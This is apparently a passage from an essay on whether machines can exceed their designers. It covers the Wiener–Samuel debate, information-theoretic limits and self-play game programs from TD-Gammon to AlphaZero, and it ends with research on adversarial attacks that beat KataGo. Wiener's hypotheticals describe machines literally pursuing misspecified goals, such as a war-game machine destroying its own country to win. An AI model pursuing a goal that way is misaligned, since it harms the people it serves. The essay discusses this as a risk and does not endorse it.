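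Wiener's main example was IBM's checkers program. He wrote that it could clearly beat its programmer after ten to twenty hours of play and learning, roughly twice the time Samuel gave. People who had played against it told him it showed originality in its tactics and in the weights it gave to different features. He concluded that such machines escape the "completely effective control" of their makers.

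That conclusion goes too far. Samuel couldn't stop the program from winning on the board, but he could turn it off or restore its earlier weights. The program also took about thirty seconds per move, which gave him plenty of time to intervene.

Wiener had a better argument about machines that act faster than people can understand them. He accepted that we might in principle understand any machine we build. But we may understand it too late to intervene, just as a driver may see a wall too late to stop the car. Such a machine needn't be cleverer than its designer. A bottle factory programmed to make as many bottles as possible might bankrupt its owner before he learned that nobody was buying them. Wiener also feared that governments would use war games to train machines for nuclear war. If the rules for winning the game didn't match what the country wanted, the machine might destroy the country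 in order to win by those rules.

A few years later, Wiener returned to the checkers program in *God and Golem, Inc.*, a short book on cybernetics and religion, and asked whether any creator can "play a significant game with his own creature". In the Book of Job and *Paradise Lost*, God contends with the Devil, whose existence and powers all come from God. If God knows and can do everything, the contest is a sham. But an inventor is a limited creator who can't foresee everything his machine will do, so he may lose. Turing had made the same point about consequences. Samuel, for example, wrote the procedure that found the program's weights, but he had to run it to learn what they were.

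Samuel replied to Wiener in *Science* in September 1960. Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* quotes him as writing that a machine is not a genie and that, "Wiener to the contrary, nothing comes out which has not been put in". In the longer extract in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he says that a machine has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are either the programmer's or "subsidiary intentions" that it derives from them by following the programmer's rules.

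This seems at first to contradict what he had written the year before. If nothing comes out that hasn't been put in, how could the program play better than he did?

Samuel could hold both views because a program's skill is separate from its goal. He let his program change the weights of its features, but not the rule that it was better to have more pieces than the opponent, which set its goal. In his 1959 paper, Samuel explained that reversing this rule would make the program play "give-away" checkers, in which a player tries to lose pieces. Practice would then only make it better at losing them. Experience could make the program more skilful than Samuel, but its goal was still the one he had chosen.

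Samuel also seems to have used "put in" very broadly. He had put in a procedure for finding the final weights, not the weights themselves. If that counts as putting in the weights, then they were virtually in the program from the start. On this interpretation, his statement is consistent with the program's beating him, because it doesn't limit how well a program can play.

But then it doesn't answer Wiener either, because none of his examples requires a machine with a will of its own. The bottle factory does exactly what its owner told it to. Wiener compared such machines to the magic in old stories, which grants wishes too literally. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory accident. Samuel was right that a machine isn't magic, but a computer can carry out a careless instruction just as literally. As a harmless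 example, one wrong sign in his own checkers program would have made it practise losing.

The subsidiary intentions Samuel describes raise a similar problem. Suppose a programmer instructs a machine to win, and it works out that it should first trap the opponent's king. The machine derived that aim from the programmer's rules, but the programmer may never have thought of it. This is harmless in a game, but in a factory or a war, people might object to the subsidiary aim if they knew about it.

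Samuel added that anyone who disagreed with him must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines. This leaves out the possibility that people are mechanical and still have wills, which Collins might have given as an answer to Clarke. Nothing Samuel built, including the checkers program, could settle the matter. A program can exceed its designer in degree by playing better, but this doesn't show whether a machine could ever have a will, which may be a difference of kind.

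Samuel didn't change his mind. In comments he drafted about one of Wiener's earlier papers, Samuel (1981) approved of Wiener's 1952 statement that the danger of machines lay in "our own stupidities and shortcomings" rather than in an independent will. He described Wiener's later fears as an "almost paranoid obsession", and accused those who shared them of blaming the computer "for man's failings". He also predicted that computers would soon take over many tasks people had thought only humans could do.

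## Information theory and the claim that nothing new can come out

Samuel replied to Wiener that nothing comes out of a machine unless someone has put it in. *Conservation of Information in Search* (Dembski and Marks, 2009) quotes a similar remark from 1956 by the physicist Léon Brillouin, who wrote that a computing machine "does not create any new information" but usefully transforms information we already have. Two theorems make this idea precise, but neither rules out a machine far more skilful than its designer.

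### What processing can't add

The first theorem is about mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces our uncertainty about another. If a friend tosses a fair coin out of sight and truthfully reports the result, the report carries one bit of information about the coin, but it would carry none if the friend always said "heads" without looking.

Suppose a camera takes a blurred photograph of a car's number plate, and a computer then sharpens the photograph. Call the plate X, the blurred photograph Y and the sharpened one Z. Z depends on X only through Y, which we can write as X → Y → Z. The data processing inequality holds for every chain of this kind:

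I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

I(X; Y) is the information that Y carries about X. The sharpened photograph can't carry more information about the plate than the blurred one did, however good the software is.

The proof is short, and *On the Upper Limit of Separability* (2017) sets it out. We can split the information that Y and Z together carry about X in two ways:

I(X; Y, Z) = I(X; Y) + I(X; Z | Y)

I(X; Y, Z) = I(X; Z) + I(X; Y | Z)

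The bar means "given that we already know". If we already have the blurred photograph, the sharpened one adds no information about the plate, so I(X; Z | Y) is zero. The last term, I(X; Y | Z), can't be negative, so I(X; Z) is at most I(X; Y).

Processing can still be very useful. *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017) notes that it can reduce the impact of noise and make a calculation feasible. A person may be able to read the sharpened plate but not the blurred one, although the blurred one carried at least as much information.

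The inequality also assumes that whoever uses the information knows the relevant probabilities. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) gives a counterexample for someone who doesn't. Suppose the answer to a question depends on how far a count is above or below its average, and we don't know the average. If someone who knows the average subtracts it from the count before giving us the result, we can predict the answer better than we could from the count itself. The improvement comes from that person's knowledge of the average.

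To apply the inequality to Logistello, we have to decide what X is. If X is what Buro knew about Othello, the theorem implies that his program can't be a better guide to his knowledge than he is, which is true but doesn't limit how well it plays. If X is the best move in some position, the rules determine it, so it isn't random. In this theory it therefore carries no information, and the inequality reduces to 0 ≤ 0. If X is something about the outside world, such as a particular opponent's habits, the program can learn about it from that opponent's games. That information doesn't pass through the designer, so the chain that the inequality assumes doesn't hold. This is also why Bigelow's remark that randomness adds no information didn't refute Ashby.

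### The shortest program

The second theorem uses Kolmogorov complexity, named after the Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, instead of probabilities. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity, because a very short program can print them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, because it has no pattern that a short program could use. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program ten or more bits shorter than itself, because there are too few short programs.

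If we write K for this complexity, f for a program and x for its input, then

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c

where c is a small constant that doesn't depend on x. The reason is simple. To print the output, we can take the shortest program for x, add the shortest program for f, and include a line that runs one after the other.

The causal adequacy principle, applied to the total cause, is true if we measure cause and effect by the length of their shortest descriptions. A computer's output then can't exceed what went in by more than a constant. But this measures complexity rather than skill, and shuffling the numbers in Logistello's tables would make it play worse without making the tables less complex.

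Low complexity doesn't imply a lack of skill either. A short program can list every string of 1,000 binary digits, even though nearly all of those strings are complex. Picking out one of them usually takes about 1,000 bits, because we have to give its place in the list. But a short program can find the first string that passes an easily described test, even if nobody has ever seen that string.

### Perfect play from a short program

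Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) is a good example, because a short program can play it perfectly. The program gives each position a score from the point of view of X, who moves first:

1. If the game is over, the score is 1 if X has won, −1 if O has won and 0 for a draw.
2. If it isn't over, try every legal move and score each resulting position by these same rules.
3. If it is X's turn, the position gets the highest of those scores. If it is O's turn, it gets the lowest.

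The program then plays whichever move leads to the best score for its side, a method called minimax. A computer can work through all 255,168 possible games in seconds.

Suppose X starts in a corner. Of O's eight possible replies, only the centre avoids a loss against perfect play. If O takes the opposite corner, for example, X takes a third corner and threatens to complete a side. O has to block, and X then takes the last corner, threatening two lines at once. The program's three rules refer only to legal moves and finished games, so someone who has always fallen for this trap can still write a program that never will and that they can never beat.

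In principle, the same method would play perfect chess. The rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes, as Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) note in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, and minimax adds only a few lines. So perfect chess has very low Kolmogorov complexity, and anyone who can write down the rules and the method has specified it, but lacks the computation to carry it out. Chess has more than 10⁴⁰ positions, and examining them at a billion per second would take more than 10²³ years.

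In the 1980s the physicist Charles Bennett proposed a measure of this missing work. The *logical depth* of an object is roughly the time a computer needs to produce it from its shortest description. (Bennett also allowed descriptions a few bits longer, in case one of them produces the object much faster.) A million zeros are shallow. So are a million coin tosses, because their shortest description is more or less a copy of them, which the computer only has to print. A table of the best move in every chess position has a short description but is probably very deep, although nobody has ruled out a short cut for an ordinary board.

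Bennett showed that a fast process is extremely unlikely to turn a shallow object into a deep one. This too resembles the causal adequacy principle, since depth has to come either from something already deep or from a long computation. But the designer doesn't have to do the computing. Depth also doesn't guarantee value, since a computer could spend a year scrambling a number and produce something deep but worthless.

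Kolmogorov complexity and logical depth help with the old problem of what it means for a cause to contain its effect. The rules of chess contain perfect play virtually, meaning that they are enough to produce it. Kolmogorov complexity ignores the computation this takes, so it treats having the rules as if it were already having perfect play. Logical depth measures how much computation is needed to derive the moves from the rules.

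### What a limited learner can find

AlphaZero, for example, learned chess from the rules alone. Its training procedure has a short description, yet training produced tens of millions of adjusted numbers that together let the program play superhuman chess. Finzi and colleagues ask where the information in those numbers came from. According to both theorems above, hardly any new information appeared, and they think this answer is "clearly missing the mark".

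They blame the assumption that an observer has unlimited time to compute. To replace it, they define a quantity they call *epiplexity*, short for epistemic complexity. Suppose a learner wants to predict some data X, using only programs that run within a time limit T. A longer program may predict better, but it costs more to write down. The best program, P\*, is the one that minimises

(length of the program) + (average number of bits needed to correct its predictions)

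The epiplexity of the data is the length of P\*, which measures how much structure a learner with that time limit can find. The number of bits needed for corrections is the *time-bounded entropy*, which measures how much still looks random to that learner. Coin tosses have high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. The sequence 010101… has little of either.

Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, these quantities can grow greatly when a computer runs a short program. A pseudorandom generator, for example, stretches a short secret number into a long string. If secure generators exist, as most cryptographers believe, no reasonably fast program can distinguish that string from coin tosses, so for a limited observer the generator has produced a lot of new randomness. This randomness isn't knowledge, but a similar experiment produced structure.

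In Finzi and colleagues' experiment, a row of 64 cells, each on or off, changes step by step. A cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its two neighbours. Those three cells have eight possible combinations, so eight bits are enough to specify a rule. The researchers applied three such rules for 48 steps to random starting rows and trained language models to predict the last row from the first.

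| Rule | What happened in training | What the data contained |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | The models soon predicted almost perfectly | Little structure, little randomness |
| 30 | The models made no progress | No structure, maximum randomness |
| 54 | The models kept improving slowly | Much structure, some randomness |

All three rules are equally short, so a rule's length does not indicate how much there is to learn from its results.

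A further test with rule 54 suggests why. As computing power increased, models that predicted the last row directly learned more and more structure, probably by recognising patterns that travel along the row and what happens when they collide. Beyond a certain point, models that also wrote out intermediate rows did better, and the measured epiplexity suddenly dropped. These models had probably found the simple rule and were applying it repeatedly. Chess knowledge may be similar. A player who could search the whole game would need only the rules and minimax, while everyone else also needs facts such as that a rook is usually worth more than a bishop.

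Finzi and colleagues also argue that a learner can acquire abilities that played no part in producing its data. They borrow an example from the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever. The author of a murder mystery can choose the murderer first and then plant the clues, but a reader must reason from the clues to name the murderer before the last chapter. In their own test, a program generated sequences of eight symbols from a table of how likely each symbol was to follow another. The models received the table with some entries missing, followed by the sequence. They learned to use the entries they had and to estimate the missing ones from the sequence, though the program had not estimated anything to generate it.

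Epiplexity has limits as a measure of learning. The researchers estimate it from how neural networks train, so their figures depend on which networks they tried. It also measures the amount of structure, not its usefulness. In one encouraging case, models trained on chess games with the final position placed before the moves showed higher epiplexity than models given the same games in the usual order. After further training, the models with higher epiplexity were no better at chess puzzles but clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

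### No free lunch

In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready published a result that seems much more discouraging for machines. Häggström's *Intelligent design and the NFL theorems* explains it using a search through a finite set of candidates, each with a score. The searcher tests candidates one at a time and may use the scores so far to decide what to test next. With |V| candidates and |S| possible scores, there are |S|^|V| ways to assign scores to candidates. The basic *no free lunch theorem* is that, averaged over all these assignments, every method that never repeats a test, including picking untested candidates at random, has the same chance of finding a good candidate within a given number of tests.

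An example with three boxes shows why. Each box contains either a prize or nothing, so there are eight possible arrangements. If we open the first box and find a prize, four arrangements remain. The second box has a prize in two of them, and so does the third, so we have learned nothing about the others by opening the first. The same would be true with a million boxes. Häggström compares the theorem to looking for the ace of spades in a well-shuffled pack spread face down on a table, where no order of turning over the cards is better than any other.

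The theorem depends on averaging over all possible problems with equal weight. Nearly all of those problems have no pattern, and without one, a good score for one candidate does not help predict the score of a similar one. Chess is a single problem with a lot of pattern, so the theorem sets no limit on how good a program can be at chess, or on how far it can surpass its author.

The no-free-lunch theorem applies to people as much as to machines. Averaged over all possible problems, a human engineer's methods are no better than guessing, yet engineers build bridges that stay up. If the theorem showed that machines couldn't become skilful, it would show the same of their designers.

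Random guessing isn't always hopeless. *Intelligent design explained* (2006) quotes the computer scientist Thomas English, who calculated that 916 random tests have a 99.99% chance of finding a candidate better than 99% of the rest, however many candidates there are. But that is often not nearly good enough. A set of weights for a chess program could be better than 99% of random ones and still lose to a beginner.

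### Conservation of information

William Dembski is a philosopher and a leading advocate of intelligent design, the view that living things show signs of an intelligent maker. He and Robert Marks, an electrical engineer, used the no free lunch theorem to argue that a search succeeds only because of information someone put in beforehand. They call this the conservation of information.

Their 2009 paper uses a combination lock with five wheels, each numbered from 0 to 9. There are 100,000 combinations, so eight different guesses will open the lock with probability

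p = 8/100,000, which corresponds to −log₂ p ≈ 13.6 bits.

Now suppose we learn that all five digits are even. Only 3,125 combinations remain, and the probability rises to

q = 8/3,125, which corresponds to −log₂ q ≈ 8.6 bits.

The difference, log₂(q/p), is 5 bits. Dembski and Marks call it *active information*, and it measures how much our knowledge helped. The knowledge has to be true, because if someone had wrongly told us that all the digits were odd, we would never have opened the lock.

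They apply the same accounting to Dawkins's *Hamlet* program. Suppose a program receives feedback after each guess showing which letters are in the right place. By guessing a row of A's, then a row of B's, and so on, it can identify the whole phrase in at most 26 guesses, however long the phrase is. This works only because the source of the feedback already contains the phrase. Such information, they write, "does not magically materialize but instead results from the action of the programmer".

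Dembski and Marks (2010) argue in *The Search for a Search* that finding a good search method by trial and error only moves the problem to the choice of method. Averaged over every possible method, the chance of success is still p, so at most a fraction p/q of methods can have a chance as high as q. For the lock, that fraction is 1 in 32, so finding such a method blindly takes at least 5 bits of information, which is exactly what the method would supply. Under stricter conditions, they prove that the information needed to find a method grows exponentially with the information it supplies. Adding further levels of search doesn't help, because the same problem comes up at each one.

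This is the strongest modern argument for something like the causal adequacy principle. It has exact definitions and correct theorems, and it is right that luck alone doesn't explain why some searches succeed. Dembski has continued to develop it. In *Nature's Missing Law of Information*, he announces a 2025 monograph subtitled "Search Processes Only Redistribute Existing Information", and he has also applied the idea to artificial general intelligence.

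### Who has to know the answer?

Häggström's main objection is that real problems don't come from a uniform draw over all possible problems. Dembski had used the no free lunch theorem against evolution, with DNA sequences as the candidates and fitness as the score. If fitness were assigned uniformly at random, changing one letter of a healthy person's DNA would be as bad as replacing the whole genome with random letters. But people are born with new mutations all the time, and nearly all of these people survive. Similar sequences tend to have similar fitness, which allows selection to work by small steps.

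Assuming a uniform draw over all problems is very different from having an open mind, though Dembski and Marks defend the assumption with Bernoulli's principle that if we know nothing, we should treat all possibilities as equally likely. In an earlier version of the paper (2005), Häggström imagines testing a thousand pairs of neighbouring DNA sequences and finding that the two sequences in a pair nearly always have similar fitness. Anyone would expect the next pair to be similar too. Under the uniform assumption, however, the first thousand pairs are no evidence about the next one, which amounts to assuming in advance that nobody can learn from experience.

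Dembski replies that if real problems do have helpful patterns, something must have put them there. Häggström thinks the patterns need no special explanation, because "like causes tend to have like consequences" throughout science. Felsenstein and English (2015), in *Fitness surfaces and searches*, trace them to ordinary physics, in which distant things usually affect each other only weakly, so a small change tends to have limited effects. They suggest that who arranged the laws of physics is a question for cosmologists rather than biologists.

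Felsenstein and English also object to averaging over every search method, because the average includes methods that ignore fitness or even select the worst candidates. Their example is a simple search that starts from a random sequence of 1,000 DNA letters, checks all 3,000 sequences that differ by one letter, and moves to the fittest. After one step, this search is about 3,000 times more likely than a single random draw to have found the fittest sequence of all. Even when English assigned fitness at random, the search typically stopped at a sequence fitter than 99.98% of all others.

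This second result is weaker than it looks, because the climber tests thousands of sequences. By the no free lunch theorem, the same number of random tests would do just as well if fitness had no pattern, so the climber's advantage over random testing comes from patterns in the landscape. Dembski and Marks already count the extra tests as active information. Making Q guesses instead of one adds about log₂ Q bits, so 3,000 guesses add about 11.6 bits.

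But this allowance also undermines their claim about the programmer. If trying more candidates adds active information, a computer can supply it by working longer. In noughts and crosses, only one of the eight replies to a corner opening holds the draw, so a program that always finds it has 3 bits of active information over a random choice. The program can find that reply by playing out the possible games, even if the programmer did not know which it was.

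Dembski and Marks could correctly answer that the programmer put in the rules and the method. But a programmer can put in information in that sense without knowing what follows from it, so their conservation law doesn't imply that a machine can't surpass its designer.

The same point applies to another of their own examples, a safecracker who can do better than chance by listening to the tumblers of the lock. Neither he nor whoever taught him to listen knows the combination. The lock supplies the information, just as the results of games would supply it to Ashby's chess machine.

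Only the total-cause reading of the causal adequacy principle survives. On this reading, everything that went into a machine, including the computation it performed, must together be enough to produce what it can do. The designer doesn't need to have the answer, and in many cases nobody has it until the machine finds it.

This version of the principle rules some things out, unlike the version based on virtual containment, which seemed empty. No software can recover a number plate from a photograph that has lost every trace of it, and no method can find a card in a well-shuffled pack faster than chance without some clue. A computer that had only the rules of chess could, given enough time, work out how to play perfectly, but it could never work out who won the world championship in 1972.

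## Programs that learned by playing themselves, 1992 to 2025

No computer is fast enough to work out perfect chess from the rules, but a program can work out part of it through self-play. It plays a game against itself, scores the outcome, adjusts its numerical weights to fit and plays again. Samuel's checkers program did this in the 1950s with 16 weights. From the early 1990s, programs with far more weights used the same loop to match the best human players and later surpass them.

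These later programs are neural networks, which are large formulas made of many simple units joined by connections with adjustable weights. For a game, the network takes a description of the board and produces numbers, such as an estimate of who will win.

### TD-Gammon

Gerald Tesauro of IBM wrote TD-Gammon, a program that plays backgammon. In *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, Tesauro (1995) explains that searching far ahead was impractical because each turn has 21 possible dice rolls with about 20 legal moves for each, so the possibilities multiply by several hundred every turn. A backgammon program therefore needs to judge positions well, and programmers had found it extraordinarily difficult to copy that judgement from experts.

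TD-Gammon learned to judge positions by playing against itself. Its network estimated how likely each side was to win, and the program chose the move that led to the best estimate for the side to play. After every move, training shifted the previous estimate towards the new one, much as Samuel's program had done. At the end of the game, it corrected the last estimate using the actual result. Over many games, information about the results spread back from the final positions towards the opening.

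The network started with random weights, so it played randomly at first. Early games could last several thousand moves, compared with 50 or 60 in games between people. But within a few thousand games the network had learned to hit exposed checkers and protect its own. The best network given only the raw position played 200,000 games and reached a strong intermediate level, about as good as Neurogammon, an earlier program that Tesauro had trained on expert games, with extra inputs describing things experts look for. When Tesauro gave those extra inputs to the self-taught networks as well, they became much stronger than any previous backgammon program.

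In 1991, TD-Gammon lost 13 points over 51 games against three leading players. An improved version lost 7 points over 38 games in 1992, and a later one lost a 40-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point. Although the program didn't outscore its opponents in these tests, Kit Woolsey, then ranked third in the world, wrote that its judgement of positions was "far better than mine". He still had the edge in some technical situations.

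Experts also changed how they played. For 30 years, nearly all of them had played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by "slotting", which leaves a checker exposed in the hope of making a valuable point next turn. In 1992, Robertie published an analysis in which TD-Gammon played out the alternatives many times and got better results by splitting the two rearmost checkers. The analysis could have reflected the program's errors, since the program played both sides. But a few top players tried the split in tournaments and did well, and by 1995 slotting had almost disappeared from serious competition.

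### AlphaGo and move 37

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. According to *Learning to Play*, no scientist had found good rules of thumb for judging Go positions, so programs had to learn to judge them.

AlphaGo, built by the London company DeepMind, first learned to imitate human players. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how the team trained a network on 30 million positions from human games until it could predict the human's next move 57% of the time. They then had a copy of the network play against earlier versions of itself and adjusted it towards the moves that won. The copy beat the original in more than 80% of games. Neither network looked ahead, so the improvement came from self-play rather than deeper calculation.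 A separate network learned from self-play games to predict the winner, and a search program used the networks to choose moves.

AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, 4–1. Its 37th move in the second game was so unusual that professional commentators at first took it for a mistake, as DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026). About a hundred moves later, the stone proved to be in exactly the right place for AlphaGo.

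Fan Hui, quoted by the Barbican Centre, said AlphaGo calculated a one in ten thousand chance that a human would choose move 37. That figure doesn't measure how good the move was. A program that only imitated people would almost never have played it, but AlphaGo's search and its experience of self-play favoured it. People can find such moves too. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* gives the same odds for Lee's move 78, which helped him win the fourth game.

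AlphaGo still relied heavily on human games. Its search worked better with move suggestions from the imitation network than with those from the stronger copy trained by self-play. Silver and colleagues thought this was because people consider a wider variety of promising moves. It was therefore unclear how strong a program could become without human games.

### One turn of the AlphaGo Zero loop

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described in 2017, learned without any human games. It has one network, which takes in the current position and the moves leading up to it. The network produces a probability *p* for each possible move and a value *v* between −1 and 1, which estimates whether the player to move will win. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a loop that works like this:

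1. **Search.** From the current position, the program runs 1,600 simulations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation follows a line of moves until it reaches a position the search hasn't yet examined. The network evaluates that position, and the program uses the result to update the average value of every move along the line. Later simulations favour moves with a high average, and moves that the network considers likely but the search has hardly tried.
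2. **Play.** The program counts how often the search tried each move and turns the counts into new probabilities, called π. It uses these to choose its move.
3. **Score.** The program plays both sides to the end of the game. The result, *z*, is 1 for the winner and −1 for the loser.
4. **Adjust.** The training procedure changes the network's weights so that *p* gets closer to π and *v* gets closer to *z*.
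5. **Repeat.** The improved network guides the next games. In this version, a new network first had to win more than 55% of 400 test games against the best one so far.

The adjustment in step 4 reduces this quantity, summed over many positions:

(z − v)² − Σ π log p + a small penalty for large weights

The first term is large when the network was wrong about who would win, and the second is large when it gave a low probability to moves that the search rated highly.

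Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 70% and move B 10%. The search starts with A, finds that the opponent has a strong reply, and turns to B. If B ends up with 1,200 of the 1,600 simulations, its new probability is 75%. Training then raises the network's probability for B from 10% towards 75%. In a similar position next time, the search can start with B and use more of its simulations on the moves that follow.

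The loop works because the search usually finds better moves than the network does alone. A bad move can look fine at first and obviously bad three moves later, and the search evaluates the later position. If it reaches the end of the game, it can use the rules to determine the result instead of estimating it. Training teaches the network to recognise immediately what previously took a search to find, and the better network then makes the search stronger. If the search stopped finding improvements, the network would have nothing more to learn from it.

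Search made the final network much stronger, raising its Elo rating from 3,055 to 5,185. Elo measures playing strength, and a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. Taken literally, the 2,130-point gap means that the network without search would win about one game in 200,000 against the network with search.

After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was greedily capturing stones like a human beginner. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won all 100 games against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. A larger AlphaGo Zero network, trained for 40 days, then beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. Master used the same learning method but also had human games and hand-made inputs, and it had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

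DeepMind also trained a network of the same design to imitate human experts. This network predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero's did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day. The two programs had learned different things. AlphaGo Zero discovered many standard corner sequences for itself, then came to play previously unknown variations of them more often. But it was surprisingly slow to learn ladders, long chases across the board that are among the first things human players learn.

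### AlphaZero in chess

AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and Go, with a separate network for each. Its main opponent in chess was Stockfish, one of the strongest programs in the world. Stockfish scored positions using features that people had designed, such as pawn structure and king safety, and searched with many refinements specific to chess. AlphaZero started with the rules and random weights.

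AlphaZero first played a match against the chess program Stockfish in 2017. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none, with each program taking one minute per move. The 2018 match was a better test because it was ten times as long and gave each side three hours per game, plus 15 seconds per move. Stockfish also had as many processor cores as in the computer chess championship it had won. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports that AlphaZero won 155 of the 1,000 games, lost 6 and drew the rest.

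AlphaZero beat Stockfish even when it had a tenth of the thinking time. It examined about 60,000 positions per second, a thousandth as many as Stockfish, so it didn't win by searching more. In several games, it gave up pieces for an advantage that appeared only much later. DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaZero* by Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), says chess players found its style "unconventional".

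AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, but that figure understates the computation involved. The full nine-hour training run used 5,000 specialised processors to generate games, which would have taken a single processor about five years. DeepMind later adapted the approach in AlphaTensor, which finds algorithms, and AlphaProof, which finds mathematical proofs.

### How much did the designers put in?

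A sceptic can object that people supplied the rules, the network's structure and the search method, so these programs contain more of their designers' knowledge than a phrase like "without human knowledge" suggests. The table lists what each program's designers supplied and some of what they didn't know.

| Program | What the designers supplied | What they didn't know |
|---|---|---|
| TD-Gammon | The rules, a network, a learning formula and, in the strong versions, inputs based on expert concepts | How much each feature of a position was worth, or that splitting was better than slotting |
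| AlphaGo | The rules, 30 million positions from human games, hand-made inputs and a search method | When to depart from human practice, as in move 37 |
| AlphaGo Zero | The rules, a scoring system, the symmetries of the board, a network design and a search method | The new corner sequences, or any strategy for beating AlphaGo |
| AlphaZero | The rules of each game, with the same network design and search method for all three | Which long-term sacrifices would beat Stockfish |

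The sceptic is right that the engineering matters. When DeepMind gave the older AlphaGo a newer type of network, its rating rose by more than 600 points, and combining its two networks into one added about 600 more. Earlier researchers had introduced the search method specifically for Go. DeepMind also chose games that a computer can simulate perfectly and score unambiguously. Tesauro pointed out that a program learning to trade shares, by contrast, might have only a fixed amount of past data.

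AlphaGo Zero is still a counterexample to the causal adequacy principle if the principle is read to mean that a machine can't exceed its designers. Fan Hui, the professional who had lost 5–0 to an early version of AlphaGo, co-wrote the AlphaGo Zero paper. AlphaGo Zero's final rating was about 2,000 points higher than that early version's. The team can't have put the ability to play Go at that level into the program, because none of them had it.

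The total-cause reading fits the facts much better, since it also counts the millions of games and the computation that went into them. Every item in AlphaGo Zero's row of the table was in place before its first game, when it chose moves at random. Three days later, after nothing but play, scoring and adjustment, it could beat AlphaGo 100–0. So the sceptic can say that the designers' contribution already contained all this skill, but only virtually.

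The network's structure may have contained hidden knowledge of Go, since it suits a game where the same local patterns matter all over the board. But a close match to the game can't have been essential, because AlphaZero used the same structure for chess and beat Stockfish. The structure suits chess less well, as a queen can cross the whole board in one move and pawns behave differently on different rows.

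The learning formula wasn't essential to TD-Gammon either. In *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, Pollack and Blair replaced it with a much cruder method. They began with a network whose weights were all zero, had it play slightly altered copies of itself, and shifted its weights towards those of the copies that won. This method, which is close to Ashby's idea of varying a machine at random and selecting by results, also produced a competitive backgammon player.

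People supplied the goal in every case. With AlphaGo, they chose the game and defined what counted as winning. Hassabis regards this as a limit and writes that true invention would mean coming up with a game as deep and elegant as Go, not only a new strategy for playing it. That is a reasonable standard for originality, but a program can play better than its designers without meeting it.

### Losing to a simple trick

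Go programs far above human level turned out to have a serious weakness. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, studied KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which also learns by self-play. They trained an opponent, or "adversary", only to beat KataGo, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's training took.

The first adversary got KataGo to end the game while KataGo was behind on points, and a simple extra rule stopped that. The second was harder to stop. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often falls only one move before the capture. The adversary won 97% of its games against KataGo playing at a level well above any human. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo ran ten million simulations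 per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer.

The adversary is bad enough at Go that amateurs can beat it. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned its trick by studying its games, and then won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo program online, without help from a computer. He also won after giving it nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other people have since beaten several other leading programs in the same way.

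KataGo beats professionals, the adversary beats KataGo, and amateurs beat the adversary. Because of this circle, even skill at a single board game can't always be ranked on one scale, although Proclus assumed that any two things can be. KataGo exceeds its human designers in ordinary play but not in every position, because a beginner can learn to defend the ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences against newly trained adversaries.

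| Defence | What it achieved | How new adversaries did |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo's developer added ring positions to its self-play games | It stopped the original attack | A new ring attack won 56% of games against the May 2024 version. A different trick won 91% against the December 2023 version. |
| Nine rounds of training, alternating between attack and defence | The program beat all the earlier adversaries it had trained against | The last adversary in the series won 42%, and one trained from an early starting point won 81% |
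| A different type of network, called a vision transformer | It reached professional level | Ring attacks still beat it |

The win rates aren't directly comparable, because KataGo searched much more in some tests than in others. The 56% and 42% figures come from tests with 65,536 simulations per move, and the 91% and 81% figures from tests with 512. The defences made some attacks less reliable, and more search helped. But the adversary that won 81% of its games had used less than 5% as much computation as the program it beat. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring, and a person who understood the first one could easily handle them.

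Since changing the type of network didn't remove the weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that plays only copies of itself may never face a strategy it wouldn't use, and so never learn that it misjudges the resulting positions. Tesauro warned of this in 1995. He thought the dice helped TD-Gammon by forcing it into a wide variety of positions. In a game without dice, he wrote, a program might develop a "horrible strategy" that nevertheless worked against itself. In both versions of the loop, a program can therefore improve at the kinds of games it tends to produce and still have weaknesses in others.

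### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Human players can sometimes acquire part of a program's advantage. Backgammon experts did so when they copied TD-Gammon's opening moves, but someone can copy a move without understanding why it is good. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, a 2023 preprint by Schut, Tomašev and colleagues that was later published in *PNAS* (2025), describes a way to extract more general chess concepts from AlphaZero, including some that appear to go beyond existing human knowledge. The researchers gave four top grandmasters positions that illustrated these concepts, and the grandmasters became better at solving such positions.

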